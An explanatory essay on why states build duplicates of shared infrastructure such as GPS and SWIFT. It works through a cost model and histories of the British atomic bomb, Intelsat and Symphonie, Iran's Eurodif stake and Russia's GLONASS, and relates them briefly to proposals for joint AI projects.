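# Building duplicate systems after threats of exclusion from shared infrastructure

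## What exclusion from a shared network is, and what a duplicate costs

A shared network is infrastructure that several states rely on but that one or a few of them can control or restrict. Examples are GPS, the satellite navigation system that the United States runs, and SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks around the world send each other payment instructions. Exclusion happens when whoever controls such a network cuts a state off from it or degrades the state's service. Governments that fear exclusion sometimes build a duplicate system, a second network under their own control that does the same job. Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and the European Union's Galileo all do what GPS does. Russia's SPFS carries payment messages as SWIFT does, while China's CIPS clears and settles payments in yuan. A state that builds a duplicate and keeps using the shared network has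 a hedge against exclusion.

Proposals for joint AI projects have revived the question of why states duplicate shared systems. Under these proposals, several governments would develop the most capable AI systems together, partly to stop racing one another. A member that doubted its partners might keep its own program, and enough such programs could restart the race. States have already faced this kind of choice in navigation and payments, with real money at stake.

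### How a hub becomes a chokepoint

Accounts of the power to exclude usually start with *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), which first considers the shape of networks. Thousands of banks could in principle deal with one another along thousands of separate paths, but their traffic gathers at a few hubs for ordinary commercial reasons. Newcomers tend to connect where others already have, and a central operator works more cheaply than many scattered ones. A network also becomes more useful to each user as others join (a network effect), so a bank that moved alone to a better rival would find hardly anyone there to send messages to.

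SWIFT grew in this way, and it began as something close to a duplicate. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own system for messages between banks. Its competitors and a number of European banks worried about becoming dependent on it, so they set up SWIFT in 1973. The cooperative sent its first message in 1977, when roughly 500 firms in 22 countries used the network. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year. The founders wanted efficiency among member banks, and Farrell and Newman describe the network's dominance as an accident.

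A state with legal or physical authority over such a hub can read the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also limit or penalize other parties' use of the hub, and this "chokepoint effect" is the source of exclusion. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the general condition in terms of bargaining, where an actor exploits its position in a network to gain an advantage over the others inside it.

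Iran is the clearest early case. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In February 2012, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself for serving Iranian institutions. In March, the European Union banned financial messaging services to the banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in negotiations over its nuclear program.

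How much a state should fear exclusion depends partly on the limits of the controller's power. The controller needs jurisdiction over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies suited to excluding others. Farrell and Newman doubt that the European Union would have acted against Iran's banks without American pressure, or that the United States could easily have done so against united European opposition. On the internet, the United States controlled the hubs but lacked the legal means to cut other states out, so it monitored traffic and blocked very little. The oil market has no comparable hub because buyers can turn to many sellers. Farrell and Newman call their case histories a "plausibility probe", which is fair because two cases can illustrate the mechanism but can't show how often it works.

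They also expect resistance. States that have suffered or fear exclusion may withdraw from a network or try to reshape it, and they remain locked in only while the benefits exceed the costs. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications that carried international trade, and Germany responded to British control of submarine cables by trying to develop wireless. It is disputed whether today's duplicate systems have weakened the power to exclude, and economists have applied formal models of coercion and fragmentation to the question.

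### Four satellites and a clock

GPS fits this account only in part, because the United States designed, launched and operates the whole system and did not have to take control of a hub that private firms had built. The physics of the system makes it easy for a government to degrade and expensive to copy.

Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of sending, which it takes from atomic clocks. A receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would fix a point in space if the receiver's own clock were perfect. Very few receivers have such a clock, as *The Global Positioning System (GPS)*, an introduction to the subject, points out, and an error of one microsecond puts every distance out by 300 metres. Fortunately the error is the same for every satellite. The measured distance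 to any satellite is therefore

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

and the true distance depends on the receiver's three coordinates. That makes four unknowns, the coordinates and the clock error, and four satellites supply the four equations.

GPS satellites fly at about 20,200 kilometres and circle the Earth twice a day, according to NOAA's *What is GPS?*, so each spends most of its time away from any given country. The United States plans on 24 working satellites to keep at least four in view from virtually any point on the planet. A state that wants dependable service from similar orbits has to pay for roughly global coverage, even if it cares only about its own territory. It can manage with fewer satellites by placing them in higher orbits that stay over one region.

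GPS satellites broadcast an open signal, free to everyone, and restricted signals for the American military and the users it authorizes. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the open signal, a practice called Selective Availability, by introducing small errors into the satellites' reported positions and clocks. This limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced the end of the practice on 1 May and told civilian users to expect fixes up to ten times more accurate. The change reached the whole constellation at once, a few minutes after midnight, and nobody had to modify a receiver. This showed users how completely the quality of their service had depended on a decision in Washington.

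Washington has since tried to make its 2000 decision to end Selective Availability permanent. In September 2007 it chose to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, and *Selective Availability*, a page on the US government's GPS website, says the country has no intention of using it again. But Selective Availability degraded the signal for the entire world, including American civilians, and could not target one region, so the military turned to denying the signal in a chosen area instead. In a policy statement of March 2003 the government said that it could prevent hostile use of GPS in a theater of operations without disturbing civilian users elsewhere. The 2000 decision would therefore do little to reassure a defence ministry planning for a war with the United States. Some Chinese accounts hold that China lost GPS through this kind of regional denial in 1996, during a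 crisis over Taiwan.

### Message, clearing, settlement

A cross-border payment has more places at which someone can block it than a domestic one. The Bank of England's *Cross-border payments* explains that banks hold accounts with one another and make a payment by debiting an account in one country and crediting one in another, so no money physically travels abroad.

Suppose an importer in Ankara owes money to an exporter in Seoul. The importer's bank first sends a message with instructions to pay the exporter a certain amount. SWIFT and SPFS only carry these messages. The banks or a clearing house then work out who owes what to whom, which is called clearing. Settlement is the transfer of funds, when the account balances change. If the two banks hold no accounts with each other, they need a correspondent, a third bank with which both have accounts. Payments between uncommon pairs of currencies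 may need a chain of correspondents. Each bank in the chain adds fees and compliance checks, and each can update its balances only while its country's settlement system is open. A cross-border payment can take several days and cost up to ten times as much as a domestic one.

Clearing can reduce the amount of money that has to move between banks. If bank A owes bank B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80, then paying each debt separately moves 270. If the debts are netted, A pays 10 each to B and C, and only 20 moves. The textbook chapter *Payments Infrastructure* reports that CHIPS, a private American clearing house, nets payments this way and handles roughly $1.8 trillion a day. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system, settles each payment individually and in full as it arrives.

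A bank that loses SWIFT keeps its accounts abroad and can still instruct its correspondents by slower, clumsier means if they are willing to accept the instructions. Losing the correspondent is worse, because even a faultless messaging system cannot make a bank in New York debit the account. A duplicate for messages alone therefore leaves dollar settlement as exposed as before. This is why the difference between SPFS, which replaces messaging, and CIPS, which replaces clearing and settlement, matters.

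### Who has to join

Navigation and payments differ most in what users must do to adopt a duplicate. A phone can receive signals from GPS, GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo together, and its owner need not know that the last three exist. GPS World's *New receivers for more signals* estimates that more than 40 satellites can be in view at once with all four systems running, and having more satellites improves position fixes between tall buildings. Chip makers therefore have a reason to support a new system whatever they think of the government behind it. By 2018 only around 30% of receivers used GPS alone, according to the European GNSS Agency's *GSA publishes GNSS User Technology Report* (2018). In 2024 more than 95% of smartphones could use Galileo, according to EUSPA's *GNSS and your phone* (2026).

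EUSPA, the agency that runs Galileo's services, bases its figure on whether a device can use Galileo. A phone that combines Galileo with GPS therefore counts even if its owner would never notice the loss of Galileo. This is the right measure for insurance, because those phones would still have a satellite signal if GPS failed.

A bank that installs a new payment messaging system gets nothing from it until the bank at the other end has installed it too. SWIFT's 11,000 institutions form about 60 million possible pairs. A rival with 500 members, under 5% as many, would form about 125,000 pairs, or 0.2% of SWIFT's total. This comparison overstates the rival's disadvantage, because most pairs of banks never deal with each other, and a country that trades mainly with two or three neighbours may need only their largest banks to join. A government can also order its own banks to join, which at least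 keeps domestic payments running, but it has no such authority over foreign banks. Those banks may have to weigh a little extra business against the risk of secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned party.

### When the insurance pays

A state deciding whether to build a duplicate is like a householder deciding whether to buy fire insurance. Let *p* be the probability that the controller excludes the state during the duplicate's lifetime, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the full cost of building and running the duplicate. On the simplest view, the state should build if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

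A hypothetical country depends on a rival's navigation satellites and estimates that exclusion would cost it $60 billion, including losses from stalled transport and weakened armed forces. Its own global constellation would cost $10 billion over twenty years. If the chance of exclusion in that period is 10%, the expected loss is $6 billion and the constellation is not worth building. At 25%, the expected loss is $15 billion and the country should build it. The break-even probability is one in six, the cost of the constellation (*C*) divided by the loss from exclusion (*L*).

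However, governments rarely have to choose between a full duplicate and none. Suppose a regional constellation, covering only the country and its surroundings, costs $3 billion and averts 70% of the loss. A fallback of ground-based radio beacons, plus sensors that track a vehicle's motion without outside signals, costs $0.5 billion and averts $25 billion of the loss. If the country buys both, the regional constellation averts 70% of the $35 billion loss that remains after the fallback.

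| Option | Cost ($bn) | Loss averted if exclusion comes ($bn) | Expected net gain at 10% ($bn) | Expected net gain at 25% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global constellation | 10 | 60 | −4.0 | +5.0 |
| Regional constellation | 3 | 42 | +1.2 | +7.5 |
| Ground fallback | 0.5 | 25 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Fallback and regional constellation | 3.5 | 49.5 | +1.5 | +8.9 |

At a 10% chance of exclusion, the country should buy only the cheap fallback. The regional constellation would be worth buying on its own, but not once the country has the fallback. At 25%, the country should buy both. The global constellation now passes the simple test but is still the worst option in the table. Compared with buying both smaller systems, it would prevent another $10.5 billion in losses if the country were excluded, but it costs $6.5 billion more, so it becomes the best choice only if the chance of exclusion exceeds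 about 62%. A state that builds a full global system at lower odds must want something besides insurance or expect far greater losses.

For a payment network, the calculation must also include the share of the loss that the duplicate would avert. Suppose a messaging system costs only $0.5 billion and the country again faces a 10% chance of losing $60 billion. The system pays for itself if it averts a little over 8% of that loss. But if the loss is in foreign trade and only domestic banks have joined, the system averts none of it. Its value therefore depends on whether foreign banks join, and the government cannot buy their participation in advance as it can buy satellites.

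Governments depart from the formula in other ways too. People pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss because a fire could ruin them, and a state may reason the same way about losing navigation in the middle of a war. A satellite constellation also brings contracts and engineers, which have some value even if the country is never excluded. A country also has reason to build early, since it cannot build a constellation in the week after the signal fails.

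*p* is the hardest quantity to estimate, partly because both sides can change it. A duplicate reduces the damage exclusion would do, so the controller gains less by threatening it, but the controller may also have fewer scruples about cutting off a state that can cope. How a controller treats one state also changes other states' estimates of *p*. Farrell and Newman cite the American decision to cut off ZTE, a single Chinese telecommunications firm, from global supply chains, which appears to have led Beijing to seriously reconsider the whole country's reliance on foreign chips.

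## 1946 to 1991: states shut out of joint projects build their own

Some governments have had to judge the risk of exclusion from a joint project that they had helped to fund or staff. Britain did so in the atomic project of the Second World War, France and West Germany in the satellite organization Intelsat, and Iran in a French uranium plant. Unlike an ordinary user of GPS, a partner in such a project has a signed agreement and often a vote or a share of the output. But in all three cases the other side controlled the plants or the rockets, and the partner's rights proved weaker than they had appeared in the agreements.

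### Britain and the bomb

Britain began the world's first project to design an atomic bomb in 1941. The year before, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated that as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of thousands of tons of dynamite. British scientists pressed the Americans to take the idea seriously and helped them start the Manhattan Project in 1942. The American project soon became much larger than the British one.

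At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, on the grounds that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste war resources, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They undertook never to use the weapon against each other, and to use it against anyone else only with the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would sit in Washington and agree the program of work. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same problem would exchange information in full, but the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information on designing, building and running large plants. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would have after the war. The agreement therefore gave Britain a much weaker right to the engineering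 information it would need to make a bomb alone than to the physics.

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, both military and commercial, should continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, the signatories soon disagreed about what the phrase covered. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would speed up its own program. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited them, but much less on matters that would benefit Britain.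 Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant handing over designs for a plutonium reactor.

American officials also doubted that it was wise to help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. They worried that they might have to register a revised agreement with the United Nations, where publicity could upset talks on international control of atomic energy.

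Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946. It barred the government from sharing most atomic information with any other country, including Britain and Canada. By Arneson's chronology, the talks had already failed over plant designs before Congress passed the Act, so it turned an existing refusal into law. He still calls the Act the "inhibiting factor" in later exchanges.

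On 8 January 1947 a small committee of Attlee's cabinet decided to build a British atomic bomb. The United States had just withdrawn from the exchange of nuclear information, and the ministers feared that it would return to isolationism and that Britain would cease to be a great power. The government told Parliament about the decision in May 1948. Britain tested its first device, of about 25 kilotons, off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

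In the meantime, Britain's one source of leverage was uranium ore. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally, and stocks piled up in Britain far beyond its current needs while the American program ran short. When the Americans reopened talks in November 1947, four of the five objectives that Arneson lists concerned uranium. A settlement in January 1948 gave the United States most of the ore. In return, Britain regained limited cooperation four years before it had a bomb. The two countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, which was less than Britain wanted.

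Britain's first atomic test, in 1952, did not restore weapons cooperation with the United States. The United States tested a hydrogen device a month later, which left Britain several years behind again, and in July 1954 the British cabinet agreed to develop a hydrogen bomb. Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear design in November 1957, in a series that reached 3 megatons. In 1958 the two governments signed an agreement that restored cooperation on weapons. Congress amended the law that year to let the United States share weapon designs only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain met this condition because it had built its own weapons program.

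Other factors also pushed the United States towards cooperation with Britain. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. That year the United States also began supplying the Royal Air Force with American nuclear weapons, because British production was so slow that Britain had only 14 atomic bombs in 1956. The British program was probably necessary for the 1958 agreement, but the United States might have ignored it in a less tense year.

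Britain would probably have built a bomb even if the exchange had continued. Arneson dates its decision to start producing atomic materials to just after Japan's surrender, a year before the McMahon Act. Soon afterwards the government announced large reactors to make plutonium for research and possible military use. More American information would have made the bomb quicker and cheaper to build, but it would have done little to reassure ministers who feared American isolationism or to satisfy those who wanted Britain to remain a great power. Still, Britain did forgo large plants of its own from 1943 to 1945, when it was fighting alongside the United States and expected a share of the results.

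### Intelsat, Symphonie and the American rocket

Intelsat began in 1964, when the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a global communications satellite system. European governments had first considered threatening to build a rival but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

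The Europeans had no alternative, so they accepted terms that favoured the Americans. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. The most important decisions needed at least 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up for the purpose, managed the system. Members received satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to technical information, and their firms could win contracts if they matched competitors on price and quality. The interim rules disallowed separate regional systems. In exchange for European acceptance of these terms, the Americans promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, by which time everyone expected the American technical lead to have shrunk.

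According to the CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), supporters of the ban on regional systems argued that a government-subsidized system could take traffic from Intelsat, which had to cover its own costs. They also argued that satellites from separate systems might interfere with one another's radio signals, though experience later showed that operators could probably avoid this.

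France and West Germany were founding members of Intelsat and lost no service, but their firms got little of the work. Non-American firms won none of the contracts for the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% for the second and 6% for the third. In June 1967 the two governments merged their national plans into Symphonie, a project to build two communications satellites. They told the Americans that it was purely experimental, which would make it eligible for American technical help. Within months its sponsors admitted unofficially that they saw it as the start of a working system.

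Symphonie was poor value as an engineering project. Its cost rose from $40 million in the 1967 plan to almost $130 million by 1970, and the first launch slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The two governments had agreed to divide contracts equally between French and German firms, and they had to reassign work several times to keep the balance. In 1970 they also failed to buy several important subsystems from American manufacturers. Each Symphonie satellite would carry two television channels, compared with twelve on the fourth-generation Intelsat satellites, which the CIA expected to fly by early 1971.

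Symphonie did better as a bargaining tool. The non-American share of contracts for that fourth generation jumped to between 28% and 37%, and the CIA saw evidence that Symphonie had contributed at least a little. When talks on the permanent agreements opened in 1969, the United States proposed to keep the ban on regional systems. France led the opposition, with support from other West European countries and Japan. By December 1970 the members had accepted regional systems in principle, provided they were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no "significant economic harm".

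The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They kept the language of a single global system but added a procedure for setting up separate ones. They also capped the American vote at 40% and took the management of the system away from COMSAT. Symphonie helped to change the rules before either of its satellites flew, but it is hard to say how much, because the Americans had expected from the start to make concessions in this second round of negotiations.

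The new rules did not give France and Germany a way to reach orbit. Their engineers had designed Symphonie for Europa II, a European rocket that could lift 400 pounds to the required orbit, and had cut the number of transmitting antennas from three to two to fit it. Europa failed and its backers abandoned it, so the two governments turned to an American Delta rocket. The Americans agreed to launch Symphonie only for non-commercial use. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract with NASA, the American space agency, limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian purposes. Airbus, the manufacturer, attributes the restriction to the State Department in its company history, *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*.

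The restriction seems to have been part of a wider policy. In a memo now in the US National Archives, about a request to launch a domestic satellite for Canada, an American official warned that if the Europeans thought the Canadian satellite would be wholly independent of Intelsat, the United States would have no way to deny them launches for a regional system. American officials could defend this as protection for an organization whose members had agreed to make it financially viable. Symphonie's managers thought it was protectionism. They believed that American industry wanted time to catch up with their satellites, which held a fixed orientation in orbit, whereas American communications satellites still spun and could not carry large solar arrays.

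Two Delta rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. The satellites worked for ten years, and some 40 countries took part in experiments with them, but they never competed with Intelsat. France and Germany had duplicated the network but still depended on its controller to launch the satellites. Hubert Curien, who headed the French and European space agencies and later served as a French minister, said that Symphonie contributed to the decision to create Ariane, Europe's own launcher. Curien was not a neutral witness, and Europa's failure would have left Europe without a rocket whatever the Americans had done. But the American condition did weaken the obvious argument against paying for another rocket, that Europe could simply buy launches.

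Europeans then built the regional system that the 1973 agreements allowed. From the 1980s, Eutelsat, the European satellite organization, and Arabsat, in the Arab world, competed with Intelsat. Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor ones too. Intelsat lost much of its telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatized it in 2001.

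The Soviet Union had started a rival to Intelsat, called Intersputnik, much earlier, in 1971. The Soviets had their own rockets to launch its satellites, but Intersputnik remained tiny. Most long-distance Soviet communications were domestic, so the country had little use for an international network, and many developing countries had already joined Intelsat. Eutelsat did not need worldwide membership, because its members were neighbours with heavy traffic between them and could keep using Intelsat for calls to everywhere else.

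### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium. A plant that can enrich uranium for reactor fuel can in principle also make material for a bomb. A multinational plant can avoid this problem because customers can own part of it without learning how it works. France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Belgium founded Eurodif on this model in 1973 and put its plant at Tricastin, in southern France.

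Iran joined Eurodif after Sweden left in 1974. It took 40% of a joint company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect 10% stake. Under agreements of February 1975, Iran would lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion and could take a tenth of the plant's enriched uranium, according to the judgment of France's Court of Cassation in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. It also held 20% of Coredif, a company set up to study and perhaps build a second plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

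Iran's share gave it no control over the plant. French law alone governed Eurodif, and only France had access to the enrichment technology. Arms Control Today contrasts this with Urenco, an enrichment company that operates under a treaty between Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

Iran was the first to break off the arrangement. After the 1979 revolution, the new government stopped its payments, and in June it gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear program and would take no more enriched uranium. Eurodif and Sofidif claimed compensation and persuaded a Paris court to freeze repayment of the Iranian loan, provisionally up to nine billion francs. Iran fought the order through the French courts and lost its final appeal in 1989. By then the two governments had agreed on a partial repayment of $330 million and on international arbitration, which the Iranian parliament approved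 in May 1987, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987).

By 1991 Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. The French and Iranian foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement that July when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal, according to French press reports summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France refused. Iran had no working nuclear power station, so it had no obvious civilian use for the uranium, and France had just announced that it would sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. French officials also maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990.

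In October, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay about $716 million to three French companies over a cancelled nuclear power station (MEES, *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute*, 1991). The wider dispute ended at the close of the year, by which time France had repaid a total of $1.6 billion in loan and interest. Iran kept its shares. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. If so, Iran gave up the right it later accused France of violating, presumably to get its money back. An Areva spokeswoman confirmed that Iran had never received any enriched uranium (Reuters, *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant*, 2009).

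Iran's account of Eurodif leaves out its own withdrawal in 1979. In a letter circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010), Iran protested that it had received no enrichment service despite owning a tenth of Eurodif and making a billion-dollar loan. It also said that an American company had fuel ready to ship for a research reactor in Tehran in 1980, but the US government blocked both the export and the refund of more than $2 million. According to the letter, a German supplier stopped work the same year with nearly 70% of the fuel for the Bushehr power station finished, and France was still holding 50 tonnes of Iran's natural uranium. If Iran described these contracts accurately, they make a better case for supplying itself than Eurodif does, because the supplier's side broke them off.

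The dates also make it less likely that exclusion from Eurodif caused Iran to pursue enrichment. Iranian officials told the IAEA, in a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that they had begun to revive the nuclear program in the mid-1980s, with Bushehr as the first priority. That was several years before France refused to deliver. The exclusion may have strengthened the case for enrichment inside the Iranian government, but it cannot have started the revival.

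Iran again cited its obstructed rights as a shareholder in August 2005, when it resumed converting uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use. In a note that the IAEA published as *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005), Iran also complained of cancelled contracts and fruitless talks with European governments. It admitted that it had kept details of its program quiet, and said it did so to avoid further restrictions. This is a weak defence, because other governments could not easily tell a secret hedge against a fuel cutoff from a secret weapons program.

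Whatever part Eurodif played in Iran's original decision, it has since been a useful argument for Iran. In the mid-2000s Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and take a share in a joint plant in Russia. Arms Control Today suggested that memories of Eurodif might explain Iran's reluctance. Iran International reported that in June 2025 the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman again ruled out a multinational consortium as a substitute for enrichment at home.

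Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that month. A year later, The National (2026) reported that the strikes had destroyed or severely damaged the sites, but that much of the enriched uranium had probably survived. IAEA inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station since February 2026.

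## 1976 to 2026: GLONASS, Russia's parallel to GPS

Russia's GLONASS is the oldest rival to GPS. The Soviet Union began it as a purely military system, developed separately from its American counterpart as bombers and submarines were, rather than as insurance against losing GPS. The Soviet leadership approved the project in December 1976, three years after the official start of GPS, according to The Space Review's *The secret payloads of Russia's Glonass navigation satellites*. The Soviet armed forces were unlikely to guide their missiles by American satellites. They already had Tsiklon, a satellite system for missile submarines, but its receivers needed several hours to fix a position, which was too slow for many other uses, including the guidance of newer ballistic missiles.

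GLONASS works like GPS. A full constellation has 24 satellites orbiting at about 19,100 kilometres, though 18 are enough to cover Russia. Their orbits tilt more steeply than those of GPS satellites, which improves service in the far north. The first satellite was launched on 12 October 1982 alongside two dummies, because the factories had only one real satellite ready. Deployment took another thirteen years and continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia declared the system partly operational in 1993 and fully operational, with 24 satellites, on 18 January 1996, according to Zak's *Deployment of the GLONASS constellation*.

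### From 24 satellites to six

The first generation of satellites had a design life of three years. To keep 24 working, Russia had to launch about eight a year, or nearly three Proton rockets carrying three satellites each. It launched nine satellites in 1994 and nine in 1995, then none for three years. From 1996 to 2001 it launched nine in all, though maintaining a full constellation would have required nearly fifty.

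Russia was in an economic crisis, and its space program lost about 80% of its funding between 1989 and 1999. Meanwhile the satellites in orbit wore out. By the end of 2001 only six were fully working, according to Zak. Russian officials later said the system needed at least 18 to be of practical use, so it was barely usable for several years.

The replacements did not last long either. According to the launch and withdrawal dates in the University of New Brunswick's *GLONASS Constellation Status* (2018), the three satellites launched in December 1998 were all out of service within five years, and one launched in December 2001 lasted just over two. Because the satellites needed replacing so often, Russia lost three quarters of its constellation in six years of neglect.

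Longer-lived satellites reduced the yearly cost of maintaining GLONASS. GLONASS-M, which first flew in December 2003, had a design life of seven years, so a full constellation needed three or four new satellites a year. GLONASS-K, first launched in February 2011, has a design life of ten years, which lowers the number to two or three. RussianSpaceWeb's *GLONASS-K (Uragan-K) satellite* reports that the satellite's designers expected the longer life to halve the cost.

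### Rebuilding at $400 million a year

A presidential decree of February 1999 ordered the government to sustain and develop GLONASS, and made the civilian space agency its second customer alongside the Ministry of Defence. By the time GLONASS received substantial funding, the United States had stopped degrading the open GPS signal, which anyone in Russia could use for free. The United States had not cut Russia off, and Russian civilians had less practical need for a second system than ever. GLONASS then became a hedge, since Russia was rebuilding it while still using GPS.

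Sergei Ivanov, then the defence minister, called GLONASS a vital part of Russia's infrastructure in 2006. Twenty years later Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the space corporation Roscosmos, named navigation as an area where Russia has "absolute sovereignty", according to Interfax's *Roscosmos CEO* (2026). The satellites also do other military work, which gives the state a reason to fund them even if nobody ever blocks GPS. Since 2003 they have routinely carried sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and The Space Review found signs that the data reach a command post of Russia's nuclear missile forces.

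Funding was small at first. In August 2001 the government gave the manufacturer 600 million roubles (about $20 million) to develop GLONASS-M. It also approved a federal program for 2002 to 2011, reportedly with a budget of $420 million. Funding grew as the economy recovered, and the 2007 budget set aside 11.8 billion roubles (about $450 million) for GLONASS, twice as much as the year before. From 2001 to 2011 Russia spent 140.1 billion roubles ($4.7 billion), an average of more than $400 million a year. If the reported first budget is right, the program cost eleven times as much as planned. In 2010 GLONASS took up a third of the space agency's budget.

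Even with this money the work ran late. In December 2001 the head of the space agency promised to restore the system within three years, and his successors promised 18 satellites by 2007 and 24 by 2010. In December 2010 three satellites fell into the Pacific because the upper stage of their Proton rocket carried too much fuel. The manufacturer expected the 24th working satellite to enter service in early November 2011, but the space agency counted only 23 at the end of that month. The Space Review dates the full constellation to early 2012. In July 2013 another Proton crashed seconds after liftoff with three more satellites. The two accidents destroyed six satellites, a quarter of a full constellation, but spares in orbit kept the service running.

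Owning a duplicate system protects a state from a foreign government's decisions, but not from its own operators' mistakes. In April 2014, controllers sent the restored GLONASS satellites faulty data about their orbits, and all of them broadcast false positions for roughly half a day. Spare satellites couldn't help, because they take their data from the same controllers. A receiver that also tracked GPS could at least detect that the two systems disagreed.

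The number of working satellites has since stayed close to 24. The official count was 24 in November 2013, according to figures on the website of UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office. A later presentation on the same site reported a drop to 21 by 2016, with three more satellites in maintenance. *GLONASS Status and Prospects of Development* (Revnivykh, 2021) gave 23, and Roscosmos' *GLONASS Status and Plans of Development* (2025) gave 24 out of 26 in orbit. In early 2026, the commercial weapons database Military Periscope listed 24 active satellites and four spares in its entry *Global Navigation Satellite System (GLONASS)*.

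### Capable receivers and dependent users

Companies ship more than 25 million new receivers a year in Russia alone, according to *GLONASS the decade of transition to CDMA signals* (2023). The figure covers receivers for telecommunications, transport, farming and power companies. Like the figure for phones that can use Galileo, it counts devices that can use the system, not owners who depend on it.

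The Russian state has created much of this demand by decree. ERA-GLONASS, an emergency-call system, began operating in 2015, and since 2017 every new road vehicle has had to carry its device. After a crash, the device sends the vehicle's position and the time of the crash to a call centre, automatically or when someone presses a button. By January 2025 almost 12 million devices were connected, and the system had relayed 434,000 distress calls, according to Roscosmos. A second system, Platon, charges tolls to lorries over 12 tonnes on federal roads and has equipped 2.67 million of them.

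Platon works out a lorry's route from GLONASS and GPS together, and ERA-GLONASS uses GLONASS along with other constellations. If GLONASS failed, most of these devices should still find their position as long as GPS kept working. The mandates would help if the United States jammed or shut off GPS over Russia, because millions of cars and lorries would already have receivers that could use GLONASS, and the government would not have to hand out new ones during a war.

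To push foreign manufacturers to support GLONASS, Ivanov, by then deputy prime minister, proposed a 25% import duty in August 2010 on GPS devices that could not use it. The duty would probably have made little difference, because Broadcom, Qualcomm and other large chipmakers were already supporting both systems. *Standalone and RTK GNSS on 30,000 km of North American Highways* (2019), a study of satellite positioning for cars, reports that the number of navigation satellites available to users had more than tripled since 2010. GLONASS was the first addition, in 2011.

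Most people whose phones pick up GLONASS would barely notice if it disappeared. It exists for Russia's armed forces, which need it because the United States could deny them GPS in a war zone.

Widespread use of GLONASS does not pay for its satellites. Roscosmos offers the basic signal free to everyone and promises "unselective availability", presumably a reference to the old American practice of degrading GPS. Platon has raised about 311 billion roubles, but that money goes to Russia's road fund, so the state still has to fund new satellites every year.

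### Western parts in Russian satellites

Russia relied on foreign suppliers even while it rebuilt a system meant to make it independent. Nikolai Testoyedov, then head of the company that makes the satellites, said almost 60% of the components in a GLONASS satellite were foreign, according to UAWire's *Russia admits its GLONASS navigation satellites are made of over 50 percent*. He put the share for all Russian satellites before 2014 at 42%. GLONASS-K, the newest model when the first sanctions began, depended on Western electronics even more than GLONASS-M did.

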